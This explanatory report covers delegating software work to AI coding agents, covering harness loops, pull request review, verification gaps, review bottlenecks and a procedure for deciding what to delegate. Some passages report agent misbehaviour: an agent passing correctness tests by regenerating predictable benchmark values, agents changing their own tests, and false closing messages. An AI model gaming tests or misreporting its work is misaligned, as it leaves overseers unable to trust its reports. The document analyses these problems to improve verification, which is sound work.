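# Delegating consequential decisions to AI coding agents and verifying the software they produce

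## How software work is delegated to an AI agent

A coding agent is a language model that carries out a software task by reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps, without a person directing each one. Current examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Delegating to an agent means giving it a task and some authority to decide how to do it. People still have to choose what to delegate and then find out whether they can trust the resulting code.

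A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, such as a file editor and a command line, and controls which text it receives at each step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" in this sense, and *The Semi-Executable Stack* (Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes most current agents as language models inside such harnesses.

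*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's harness runs. The harness sends the model the user's request along with standing instructions. The model replies with either a finished message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. One task can repeat this loop hundreds of times. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message, such as a note that it has added the file the user wanted. The model may well run tests first, and Anthropic lists verifying results among the phases of a normal run, but the closing message ends the loop even if it is false.

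### One change, from request to release

Suppose a company runs a small web application with customer accounts, and customers who forget their passwords have to write to the support desk. The company wants a password-reset page.

The application's code is stored in a repository, which GitHub likens to a project's folder. The repository holds all the project's files and the revision history of each. Programmers save their changes in units called commits. They usually keep one main branch, the version from which they build the live product, and try out changes on side branches, where mistakes don't affect the live product.

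The assignment is often an issue, an entry in the repository's task list. GitHub recommends including a clear description of the problem, complete acceptance criteria and pointers to the files that need changing. A fuller version, the delegation contract, also specifies the agent's authority and what it must return. The agent will start work even if the issue is a single sentence.

When an issue is assigned to Copilot, it creates its own branch, opens a draft pull request and starts a session in a hosted computing environment, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. It pushes commits to the branch as it works and requests a review at the end. For the reset page, it would find the existing login code, add a form for the customer's email address, write the code that creates and emails a link, build the page where the customer types a new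 password, and run any tests already in the repository. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* says that each task is limited to one repository, one branch and one pull request, and each session to 59 minutes. The agent cannot push its work directly to the main branch.

A pull request is a set of changes that someone submits for review before it joins the shared code. Reviewers see it as a diff, which shows the lines added to and removed from each file. The changed code and the agent's evidence for it, such as test results, form the work package.

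Automated checks run next. A test suite is a collection of small programs that feed the application known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected results. GitHub defines continuous integration as running automated builds and tests once a person commits a change. For pull requests from Copilot, these workflows do not run until someone with write access to the repository approves them. During the run, Copilot also scans its new code for known kinds of vulnerability, for passwords and keys left in the files, and for third-party libraries with known flaws. These scans can find many problems, but they do not check whether the reset page does what the company wanted.

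A person then reviews the change by reading the diff and perhaps trying the page, and either approves it or asks for corrections, which the agent makes on the same branch. Merging adds the branch's changes to the main branch. Releasing puts the new version on the machines that serve customers. Some teams release automatically after every merge, and others release on a schedule. A delegation episode includes everything from the assignment through whatever follows the decision to accept or reject the change.

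Mistakes become harder to undo as the work proceeds. Before the merge, closing the pull request is usually enough to discard a bad change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that an agent's actions in software are unusually easy to inspect and often possible to reverse, because version control shows every edit. This is true of files, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code's own undo feature does not reach databases, deployments or other remote systems. Reverting the code also does not remove a faulty reset link from the customer's inbox.

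### Suggesting, carrying out and deciding

People say "AI wrote the code" about different arrangements. An assistant in a programmer's editor can suggest the next few lines, which the programmer accepts or rejects. An agent can carry out a task, choosing which files to open and which commands to run. In both cases, the programmer or the AI has to decide whatever the request left open, such as how long a password reset link stays valid or what the page shows when an email address isn't registered. People can easily delegate these decisions to the AI without meaning to.

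Programmers see the choices in an AI's code suggestion as they add it to the code, but they see the choices in a delegated task only later, in a diff that may run to hundreds of lines. GitHub argues that delegation is more transparent because its cloud agent records every step in a commit and a log, while decisions made in an editor session are lost unless someone commits them. That is a fair point about record-keeping, but a reviewer still has to know what to look for in the log, and a check that the agent never wrote won't appear there.

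Coding agents are designed to fill gaps in their instructions. Anthropic advises users to "delegate, don't dictate" and to trust Claude with the details. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents incomplete client requirements, the prompt instructs the agent to "choose a reasonable implementation" wherever the materials don't specify one. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) contrasts a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions by fixed rules, with a coding agent, which infers what the user probably meant and may also change its own tests.

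*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) measured how well programmers keep track of the decisions their agents made. Fourteen programmers each added two features to a web application for managing academic conferences, one with Claude Code and one with Aporia, a research tool that asks yes-or-no design questions and keeps a list of the answers. Both tools ran on the same model. Afterwards, without access to the code, the programmers described the rules their software enforced. Of the rules they described, 12.1% conflicted with the code when they had used Claude Code, compared with 4.7% when they had used Aporia. One participant wrote that unrelated users "can see nothing", but the code did not check access to the papers' PDF files and would have served them to those users. The study is small, the tasks lasted 25 minutes each, and the researchers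 were testing their own tool. Still, the participants regularly used coding agents, and they gave these descriptions right after finishing the work.

A consequential decision is a choice where a mistake would be harmful, far-reaching or hard to reverse. The PDF case shows why this definition must include choices that nobody noticed.

### The reset link that worked twice

A blog post, *The Verification Bottleneck in AI-Generated Software*, describes a real version of the password-reset task. A developer asked a coding agent for a reset flow, and in about five minutes the agent produced one with email, forms and password handling. Every path that a person would click through by hand worked. But after setting a new password, the user could open the same link and set another.

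A password reset link contains a token, a long random string that the application has stored with the account. When someone opens the link, the application checks the token and, if it matches, lets that person choose a new password. If the code doesn't then delete the token or mark it as used, the link will work again, and anyone who later finds the old email can take over the account.

The request had not said that links should work only once, and presumably no one considered whether they should be reusable. But the program has to do something when a customer opens an old link, and this one let the customer in. The agent's code determines how the software behaves wherever the request doesn't specify it.

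The missing requirement was not obscure either. The *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a well-known software-security organisation, calls for tokens that are "single use and expire after an appropriate period". It also calls for secure token storage, and for the same message and response time whether or not the account exists, so that nobody can use the page to find out who has an account. A request to "add password reset" leaves all of this to the agent. Even if the request cites the cheat sheet, someone must still choose the expiry period.

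*TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, offers a workable test of whether an agent should have known about a requirement. A requirement is explicit if an auditor can quote a clause of the prompt that states it, and implicit otherwise. If most models implement an implicit requirement without instruction, a reader can evidently infer it from the prompt. Single use was implicit here, and one run by one developer cannot show whether most models would have inferred it. *TestJack* also explains that an agent might recognise an implicit requirement and still skip it, because training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for behaviour that no test covers, and harnesses often include instructions to keep changes minimal.

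The developer caught the fault with a specification, a statement of what the software must do that is precise enough to check the software against. It was written before the code and required that the new password work afterwards and the link not work again. testRigor, a commercial product, ran these requirements, written in near-English, against the application. The first run failed because the feature did not exist yet. After the agent wrote the code, the second run failed because the link could be reused. The developer passed the failure text back to the agent, and the third run succeeded. The cycle took about twenty minutes, most of it unattended. The developer thought the agent's own tests would probably have passed from the start, because the agent would have tested the feature as it had understood it. Nobody tried that, and the evidence is one person's account of a small application,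 told partly to show off a testing tool. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also notes that generated tests can share the agent's mistaken assumptions.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether software meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether those requirements were right for what people needed. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines verification as a user's ability to assess whether an agent's outputs are correct "with respect to task requirements", so it covers only what the requirements state. The reusable link passes verification against the one-line request but fails validation. Once the specification says the link must work only once, the same link fails verification, and a machine can check in minutes what previously only people could judge.

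Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, set this out more formally. An agent revises a program P until an evaluator E, for instance a test suite, accepts it against the requirements R under a set of assumptions M about the environment in which the program will run:

E(P, R, M) = pass

Three things can still be wrong when this equation holds. First, the evaluator may have missed a violation of R, which the paper calls the evaluation gap. This is a failure of verification, and a sound mathematical proof can close the gap for fixed R and M. Second, R may differ from what the responsible people intend. This is the requirement gap, which validation is meant to detect. Third, M may differ from the real world. For example, a test of the reset page that uses a stand-in mail server cannot show whether real mail providers deliver the message.

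Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. An agent asked to speed one up delivered six times the throughput, and its code passed every correctness test. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the code regenerated them instead of storing them. The requirements did not specify that the store must keep the values its clients supply, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought to include this. A proof that the program met those requirements under those assumptions would not have revealed the problem.

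They argue that no procedure can certify that the requirement gap is closed, partly because people find it easier to judge a concrete behaviour than to state the general rule behind it. People who see a reset link work twice object at once, but fewer would specify in advance that it should work only once. Written requirements can also be wrong. The specification in the password-reset experiment was based on the assumption that the application would show a login form after a successful reset. It didn't, and the developer blamed the specification rather than the application. A failed test therefore doesn't establish whether the specification or the application needs correcting.

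### Two meanings of "verification gap"

Writers on AI-generated code use "verification gap" for two different problems. One is that agents produce code faster than anyone checks that it is right. The other is that the model cannot certify its own work.

Sonar (2026) used the phrase in the headline of a January press release, which reported that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, while only 48% always check it before committing. Sonar sells code-review and verification tools, so a shortage of verification is good for its business. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) draws on 1,149 responses from October 2025. The 48% includes only developers who "completely agree" that they always check, not those who agreed "somewhat", and the 96% includes developers who trust the code somewhat. These figures compare developers' trust in AI-generated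 code with their checking habits, and they don't measure how much code went unchecked. Press coverage shifted the term towards the amount of code. TFiR's *AI Coding Has a Trust Problem* describes the gap as developers generating code faster than they can rigorously verify it.

The other meaning comes from *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026), a proposed method for AI-assisted development. Moreira argues that no language model can determine whether its output is correct without external tools, because it produces what is plausible and has no internal function that returns "correct" or "incorrect". Moreira has not measured this, and it applies less directly to coding agents, which have tools and can run the code they write. The advice to look for evidence outside the model's own account still applies to them. Christian Kästner, who teaches software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, asked a class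 to fix a security hole in an AI agent. The coding assistant proposed an impressive-sounding confirmation protocol that did not work at all, and some 80% of the students lost marks for believing it, he told LeadDev in *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026).

From here on, "verification gap" means the shortfall between the amount of code produced and the amount whose correctness someone has adequate evidence for. For example, if a team merges 40 changes in a week and has adequate evidence for 25 of them, its gap is 15 changes. A reset page merged only because it passed the agent's own tests would be one of the 15.

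## Why supervision now limits output

A verification gap can arise because people check code carelessly or because it arrives faster than they can check it. A careless team needs better habits, while an overloaded one needs less code, quicker checks or more reviewers. Before spending money on any of these, a team should find out which stage of its work is holding up the rest.

### How much of the code AI writes

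AI companies report that AI writes a quickly growing share of their code. In April 2026, Google said AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). In June, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code it merged. Anthropic later put Claude's share of contributions to its codebase in September at more than 90%, in a filing for its stock-market listing described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic also reported in the filing that the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

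Anthropic sells the coding agent that looks good in these figures. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company does not define a "contribution", which could be one line or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also concedes that no outside party has verified several of its operating metrics.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of output. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, the total may have grown tenfold while engineers write as much as before, or it may not have grown at all because AI now does nine-tenths of the old work. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, now calls the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI influences every part of the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He prefers to cite results. In an interview covered in Mint's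 *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, he said that engineers submitted 30% more changes and rolled back a third fewer in the four weeks after Google introduced Argon, its latest AI system. Four weeks is a short time, and nobody has established how much of the improvement came from AI.

Anthropic's 45-fold rise bears more directly on supervision. For example, an engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace. Agents tend to write longer code than people do, so the increase in code overstates the increase in work done, but reviewers still have to read the extra code. Anthropic's engineers must be reading faster, reading selectively or leaving some of the reading to Claude, which also reviews code there.

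### Finding the slowest stage

A software change begins with a decision about what to build, then goes through writing, review, merging and release. A stage limits output if work piles up in front of it and adding capacity there increases finished output. Speeding up an earlier stage mostly adds to the work waiting at the limiting one.

Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to deliver a change, and an agent makes the writing ten times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, delivery takes 0.70 + 0.30/10 = 0.73 of the old time, an overall speed-up of 1/0.73, or about 1.37. Even instant writing would give a speed-up of only 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. The speed-up depends heavily on how much of the original time went to writing code. If that share had been 70%, the same agent would have given a speed-up of about 2.7.

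The calculation covers a single change from start to finish. A team with agents can also have many changes under way at once, and its output then depends on how many changes each stage can handle in a week. Supervision, meaning everything people do to direct and check delegated work, happens at several stages. Researchers have mostly measured one part of it, pull request review.

This argument depends on AI speeding up the writing of code, which was in doubt in early 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature repositories they knew well. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but it slowed them down by 19% (Bhati, 2026, *Beyond Code Generation*). Bhati warns against applying the result to later tools or to all developers. It is now mainly of historical interest,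 though it also shows that developers can misjudge their own speed. Measurements of newer tools suggest that AI does speed developers up, at least in the amount of code they produce.

### From commits to releases

The largest of these studies, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; "sync" agents, which work while the developer watches; and "async" agents, which work on a task on their own and return a pull request.

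The researchers used a matched event study. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed from then on. They drew the comparison group from the previous year because many people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The table gives the estimated rise in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to what each developer produced before.

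| Rise in output (%) | Lines changed | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228.2 | 50.8 | 35.9 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| Sync agents | 741.3 | 187.0 | 109.1 | 65.5 | 25.5 | 20.3 |
| Async agents | 658.3 | 52.4 | 33.6 | 71.8 | 13.8 | none possible |
| Sum of the three | 1,627.8 | 290.2 | 178.6 | 148.3 | 52.9 | 30.5 |

The bottom row gives the study's headline results, which Demirer and colleagues round to 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Async agents alone raised commits by about 34% and contributed nothing to the rise in releases, because they cannot publish a release. Secondary accounts often wrongly credit all three numbers to autonomous agents. Bhati, for instance, gives the 30% rise in releases as the effect "at the autonomous-agent stage". The sums also combine people who adopted autocomplete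 in 2022 with people who adopted agents in 2025, and the researchers observed no single group going through all three steps.

Some of the measured gain may occur because people try new tools when they are about to be busy. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI packaging tool, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits, far below the 109% for sync agents. The release estimates are the least reliable in the study. They cover only the minority of developers who had published releases before, and they vary by product, from 29% for Claude Code to roughly zero for GitHub's sync agent and OpenAI's Codex.

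Even so, the gains mostly shrink from left to right. The big exception is that async agents raised pull requests by more than twice as much as commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues attribute the general shrinkage to human work in the later stages, such as review and integration, which AI has not sped up as much. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At zero, extra code is useless without a matching increase in human effort, while at 1 or above, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of effort.

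In their model, if the input to a stage grows by a factor A while human effort stays fixed, the stage's output grows by

[w × A^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity and w is the weight of the incoming work relative to human effort. With σ = 0.25, ρ equals −3. If the two inputs have equal weight and the AI's contribution grows tenfold, output is multiplied by [0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5]^(−1/3), or about 1.26, a rise of 26%. Doubling the AI's contribution would raise output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

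The weight that best fits their data is 0.75 rather than 0.5, and at that weight a tenfold increase produces a larger gain, 59%. But that is the gain at one stage, and their model has five steps between a line of code and a release, each of which passes on only part of the gain that reaches it. Given autocomplete's 228% rise in lines of code, the formula predicts gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the successive steps. The measured gains were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. The fit is close, but the researchers chose the two parameters to match these same five numbers, and they describe the model as highly stylised.

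The fitted formula implies that even an infinite amount of code would raise releases by only about 9%, so autocomplete had already achieved nearly all the gain possible from writing code faster. Sync agents raised releases by 20%. If the model is roughly right, agents must also be helping with later stages. Demirer and colleagues interpret the difference the same way, and they expect the bottleneck to keep moving towards release as the tools improve.

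The study did not measure review time, so it cannot show that review is the stage responsible. Releases also vary in size, so a project that publishes monthly could put twice as much into each release without changing the count.

### The review queue

If review does limit output, changes should pile up waiting for it. The simplest queueing model shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a team can review 10 changes a day on average, that changes arrive at random, and that some take much longer to review than others. The average time from submission to the end of review is then

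1 / (capacity − arrivals) days

A change takes half a day when 8 arrive each day and two days when 9.5 arrive, so a 19% rise in arrivals quadruples the delay. Asking a team with 8 arrivals a day for a fifth more code would use up nearly all the spare capacity that keeps its queue short, though a manager might think the request safe because a fifth of the team's capacity is unused. Above 10 arrivals a day, the queue keeps growing. At 12, it grows by about two changes a day.

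The ratio of output to review capacity shows whether review can keep up. It is 0.8, 0.95 and 1.2 in these three cases. Once it passes 1, the share of changes that can get a proper review is at most one divided by the ratio. The team mentioned earlier merges 40 changes a week and has adequate evidence for 25. If 25 is the most it can examine, its ratio is 1.6, and asking everyone to be more careful will not get the other 15 properly reviewed.

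*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) uses the same ratio to estimate how many faulty changes get through review. Its model concerns changes that an agent bases on out-of-date information about a project, but the arithmetic applies to any fault a reviewer might catch. Suppose, for illustration, that one change in ten is faulty, and that reviewers can read 10 changes a day and catch 80% of the faulty ones they read. If agents produce 10 changes a day, one is faulty, and an average of 0.2 faulty changes a day get through. If they produce 20, two are faulty, but reviewers read only half the changes, so an average of 1.2 get through. Doubling the output has multiplied the escaped faults by six. Gholinejad measured none of this, and he offers a product that is supposed to help. His model also holds the catch rate fixed, whereas people hurrying through a backlog may well miss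 more.

A real team would not let its queue grow for ever. It would hire reviewers, skim the changes, or merge some without looking.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. Conditions were unusually favourable because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and many of its repositories were new.

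It reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI did not necessarily cause all of that rise. To isolate its effect, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after taking up AI tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose about 12% when developers started using AI, and most of the rest of the increase came as they gained experience with the tools. However, developers chose when to start, and two stricter statistical methods gave smaller and less certain effects.

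There is little sign that people reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, although any target of this kind encourages that. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The average developer was active on about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

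The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If these percentages apply to the same months, the number with a reviewer's comments rose from about 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. Commented reviews thus grew only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

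Delays at first followed the pattern that the queueing model predicts. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to completion, and that figure fell in early 2026. Among pull requests that received comments from a person, the same figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise. The overall figure improved because the company sent fewer changes through human review, and late in the period it began to let AI approve some of them.

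This is close to a test of whether human review was the limiting stage. Work piled up waiting for human review, and it moved faster once the company let more of it skip that review. The evidence is observational, and other things changed in the same months, but it is more direct than anything in the GitHub study.

This company doubled its pull requests by giving up some human review, which suggests that supervision caps output only for teams that insist on such review. Other teams can keep increasing output, but their verification gap will grow unless automated checks supply evidence of similar quality. How reliable AI reviewers are is a separate question.

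Review also did not limit output everywhere in the company. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. In the old code, writing a correct change may still have been the slow part. He and his colleagues suggest that this fits METR's finding about mature projects.

### What else could be holding output back

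There may be little demand for the extra software. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but people did not use more of them. Each month's new apps together still collected about the same number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or users may have no more attention to give. The researchers cannot tell which, and the usage figures cover barely a year of agent-written software. Weak demand could also explain part of the shortfall in releases, since a developer with few users has little reason to publish more often. It explains much less about the company with the target, where management was asking for more changes and reviewers fell behind, though it is unknown whether customers wanted those changes.

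A team may also run short of decisions about what to build. Making those decisions is partly supervision, since someone has to turn an idea into an assignment and settle what the agent should not decide. Other parts of the work, such as finding out what customers will pay for, have nothing to do with agents. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, AI had raised new-feature pull requests per developer by a factor of 2.1 and bug fixes by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests of all kinds. If the company had run out of worthwhile projects, developers might have filled their quotas with routine maintenance instead. The factors are approximate because the researchers sorted pull requests mainly by title, and AI tools write tidier titles than people do. They also had no access to the company's list of planned work. Their results are evidence that developers had enough to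 do, but not that they had enough good ideas.

Integration and release work is a stronger candidate, because the GitHub results fit it about as well as they fit review. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer told Eastwood that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people must finish because AI does them badly. The researchers also blame human processes that companies haven't changed. A company that releases once a month out of habit will not release more often when its reviewers get faster. Demirer suggests smaller teams, with more people working on merging, releasing and maintaining software.

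Separating these explanations requires a time stamp for every stage, which He and colleagues had only up to the merge. They compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took slightly less time to code but about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. They needed no more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from rework, though the label may mark harder tasks. This is good evidence that review was a bottleneck at this company, but without release records the researchers couldn't tell whether release was one too.

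The remaining possibility is that review slowed the company down without doing much good. Human review fell by 21 percentage points without the usual signs of trouble. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and AI-written ones fared no worse than others after controlling for author, month and size. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging AI-written code, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by almost the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general.

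This is partly convincing. About half of all pull requests already received a silent approval before the rise, and it is hard to believe that all of those approvals protected the product. A company that drops them for low-risk changes may lose very little. Finding out what human reviewers catch requires studies of review itself.

But flat revert rates are weak evidence that the skipped reviews were unnecessary. A revert happens only if someone notices the fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of fixing it. The reusable password-reset link could stay in a live product for months without causing a revert. The rate can also fall while the number of faults rises. Reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, and their share fell only because total pull requests grew faster. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code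 that becomes harder to maintain, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. Google's 2025 DORA survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, however, linked greater use of AI to less stable as well as faster delivery, Bhati reports, although a survey cannot show that AI was the cause.

A company in this position could find out by having people fully review a random sample of the changes it merged without human review and count the serious faults. If they find almost none, the company can spend reviewers' time elsewhere. If they find many, its throughput figures include work that it still has to do.

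## Choosing which decisions to delegate

A team that can properly review 25 changes a week has to decide which mistakes it most wants to catch. The best time to do this is before the agent starts, when narrowing a task costs almost nothing. One workable procedure has four steps:

1. List the decisions that the task contains, including the ones the request leaves open.
2. Estimate what a wrong choice would cost in each case.
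3. Name a check that would expose a wrong choice, and estimate how long it would take and how often it would succeed.
4. Delegate the decision if assigning it, checking it and paying for the occasional missed defect should cost less than doing the work yourself. Otherwise keep it, improve the check, or split the task and delegate only part of it.

### Decisions that nobody listed

People may not notice how much they are delegating to an agent, because a broad request can be as quick to write as a narrow one. "Make this button blue" leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. "Add password reset" lets it choose how long reset links last, whether they work more than once and how the emails are worded. "Halve the number of customers who ask the support desk for help logging in" lets it decide whether to build a reset page at all. An agent could meet that target by keeping everyone logged in for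 a year, which would leave accounts open on shared computers.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind distinguish "atomic execution", in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from "open-ended delegation", in which it may break up the objective and pursue its own sub-goals. They want the delegator to set the level of autonomy when assigning the task. But a broad request to an agent that fills gaps by itself is open-ended delegation, even if the delegator didn't intend it.

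They also borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. They argue that current AI systems comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, and may be reluctant to challenge a bad one. They would like agents to recognise ambiguous requests and ask about them. Until agents do this reliably, someone else has to check requests for ambiguity.

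Before the agent writes any code, a developer can ask it to list the choices it would have to make, and then ask a colleague what is missing. Aporia, the research tool described earlier, does something similar with its design questions. The list will still be incomplete, as Krentsel and colleagues' requirements for their key-value store were, so the assignment also needs a rule for choices that come up later, such as that the agent must stop and ask before doing anything irreversible.

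People also seem to be handing over larger tasks. Anthropic compared Claude Code tasks with freelance job postings and estimates that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% in the seven months to April 2026. Mistakes in a more valuable task are probably more serious, even if the task doesn't necessarily contain more decisions.

### What makes a decision consequential

The four properties of a possible error that matter most are how large a loss it causes, how many people or systems it affects, whether anyone can undo it, and how long it stays hidden. People easily overlook the last. If a fault wastes two hours of staff time a week and nobody finds it for half a year, it wastes 52 hours, and by then programmers may have written other code that relies on the faulty behaviour.

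A decision is easy to check if people agree on what the right answer looks like, the result is visible before release, and checking takes much less time than doing the work. The check should also not depend on the agent's own account. The table applies these criteria to some choices in the password-reset task. The entries are illustrative judgements, and another company might fill them in differently.

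| Decision | Cost of a wrong choice | Can the team undo it? | When the error shows | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the page | Some confused customers | Yes, with a small edit | Within days | Look at the page |
| How long a link stays valid | Annoyed customers if too short, stolen accounts if too long | The setting, but not the thefts | Soon if too short, perhaps never if too long | A test can confirm the number, but not that it is a sensible number |
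| Whether a link works twice | Stolen accounts | The code, but not the thefts | Perhaps after months | A test that opens the link again |
| Changing how the application stores passwords | Every customer locked out | Only with a backup | At the next login | A rehearsal on a copy of the data |

The agent can decide the layout on its own. A person should choose the expiry period, which takes a minute, and let the agent write the code. Someone should also write down that links work only once. The agent can then do the work, because an automated test can check that rule in seconds. The agent can write and rehearse the change to password storage, but a person should decide when to run it on the live data.

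A highly consequential decision can be safe to delegate if it is easy to check, as with the single-use link. The tone of the emails is hard to judge objectively but barely matters, so the agent can decide that too. People should keep the decisions that are both highly consequential and hard to check.

### Dividing work until someone can check it

Tomašev and colleagues use a longer set of criteria, describing any delegation along seven axes: who delegates, who receives the task, what the task is like, how detailed the stated objectives are, how much autonomy the recipient has, how the delegator monitors progress, and whether the recipient also delegates tasks to the delegator. Either party can be a person or an AI system.

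They list eleven task characteristics. Criticality and reversibility largely cover how big a loss could be and whether anyone can undo it, while verifiability and subjectivity cover how easy the result is to check. The others are complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints and contextuality, which is how much background information the task needs and how sensitive that information is. An agent that has to read customer records to find a fault creates a privacy risk even if its code is perfect.

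Their main rule, "contract-first decomposition", is that a delegator should hand over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps dividing the task until every part can be verified with an available check, such as automated tests or a formal proof. The delegator can also reserve some parts for people.

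If a team asks an agent to halve the number of login problems, nobody can verify the result from a diff. The request can be divided into smaller tasks that a person can check: a reset page with a written specification, a clearer error message for mistyped passwords, and a report counting support requests by cause. The team still decides which to build first.

Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but report no experiments with it. Much of their paper concerns future markets in which agents bid for work under automatically enforced contracts. A team with one coding agent has no use for such markets, but the decomposition rule doesn't depend on them.

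### Does the rule exclude too much?

Taken literally, the rule would stop people from using agents for a lot of useful work, such as proposing a design, finding out why an application is slow, or tidying code so that the next programmer can follow it. Tests can check whether tidied code still works, but not whether it is easier to read. Dividing the job into smaller parts doesn't help, because judging the readability of each part is just as subjective.

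Dividing work between agents also introduces errors. Suppose one agent writes the code that stores a password-reset token and another writes the code that checks it. Both pieces of code pass their tests, but neither deletes the token after use, because each specification left that to the other agent. The reset link therefore works twice. Someone has to verify the whole system as well as its parts.

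Tomašev and colleagues soften the rule considerably elsewhere in the paper. They accept that people will delegate work with low verifiability, but say it needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. They also set a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable, low-stakes tasks can skip the procedure because the overhead might exceed the value of the task. Above the floor, they propose cheaper and more expensive levels of assurance, because verification adds delay and computing costs, which they call a reliability premium. Some classes of task, such as financial transactions, would always require verification. They also admit that verification can fail and that errors may surface long after someone has accepted the work.

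A team can delegate an investigation if it can test the finding, even when it can't judge the search. A person may be unable to tell whether an agent searched thoroughly for the cause of a slow page, but if the agent points to a particular database query, anyone can fix that query and time the page again. A team can also delegate proposals, because it can easily throw away a bad draft design if nobody has built on it yet.

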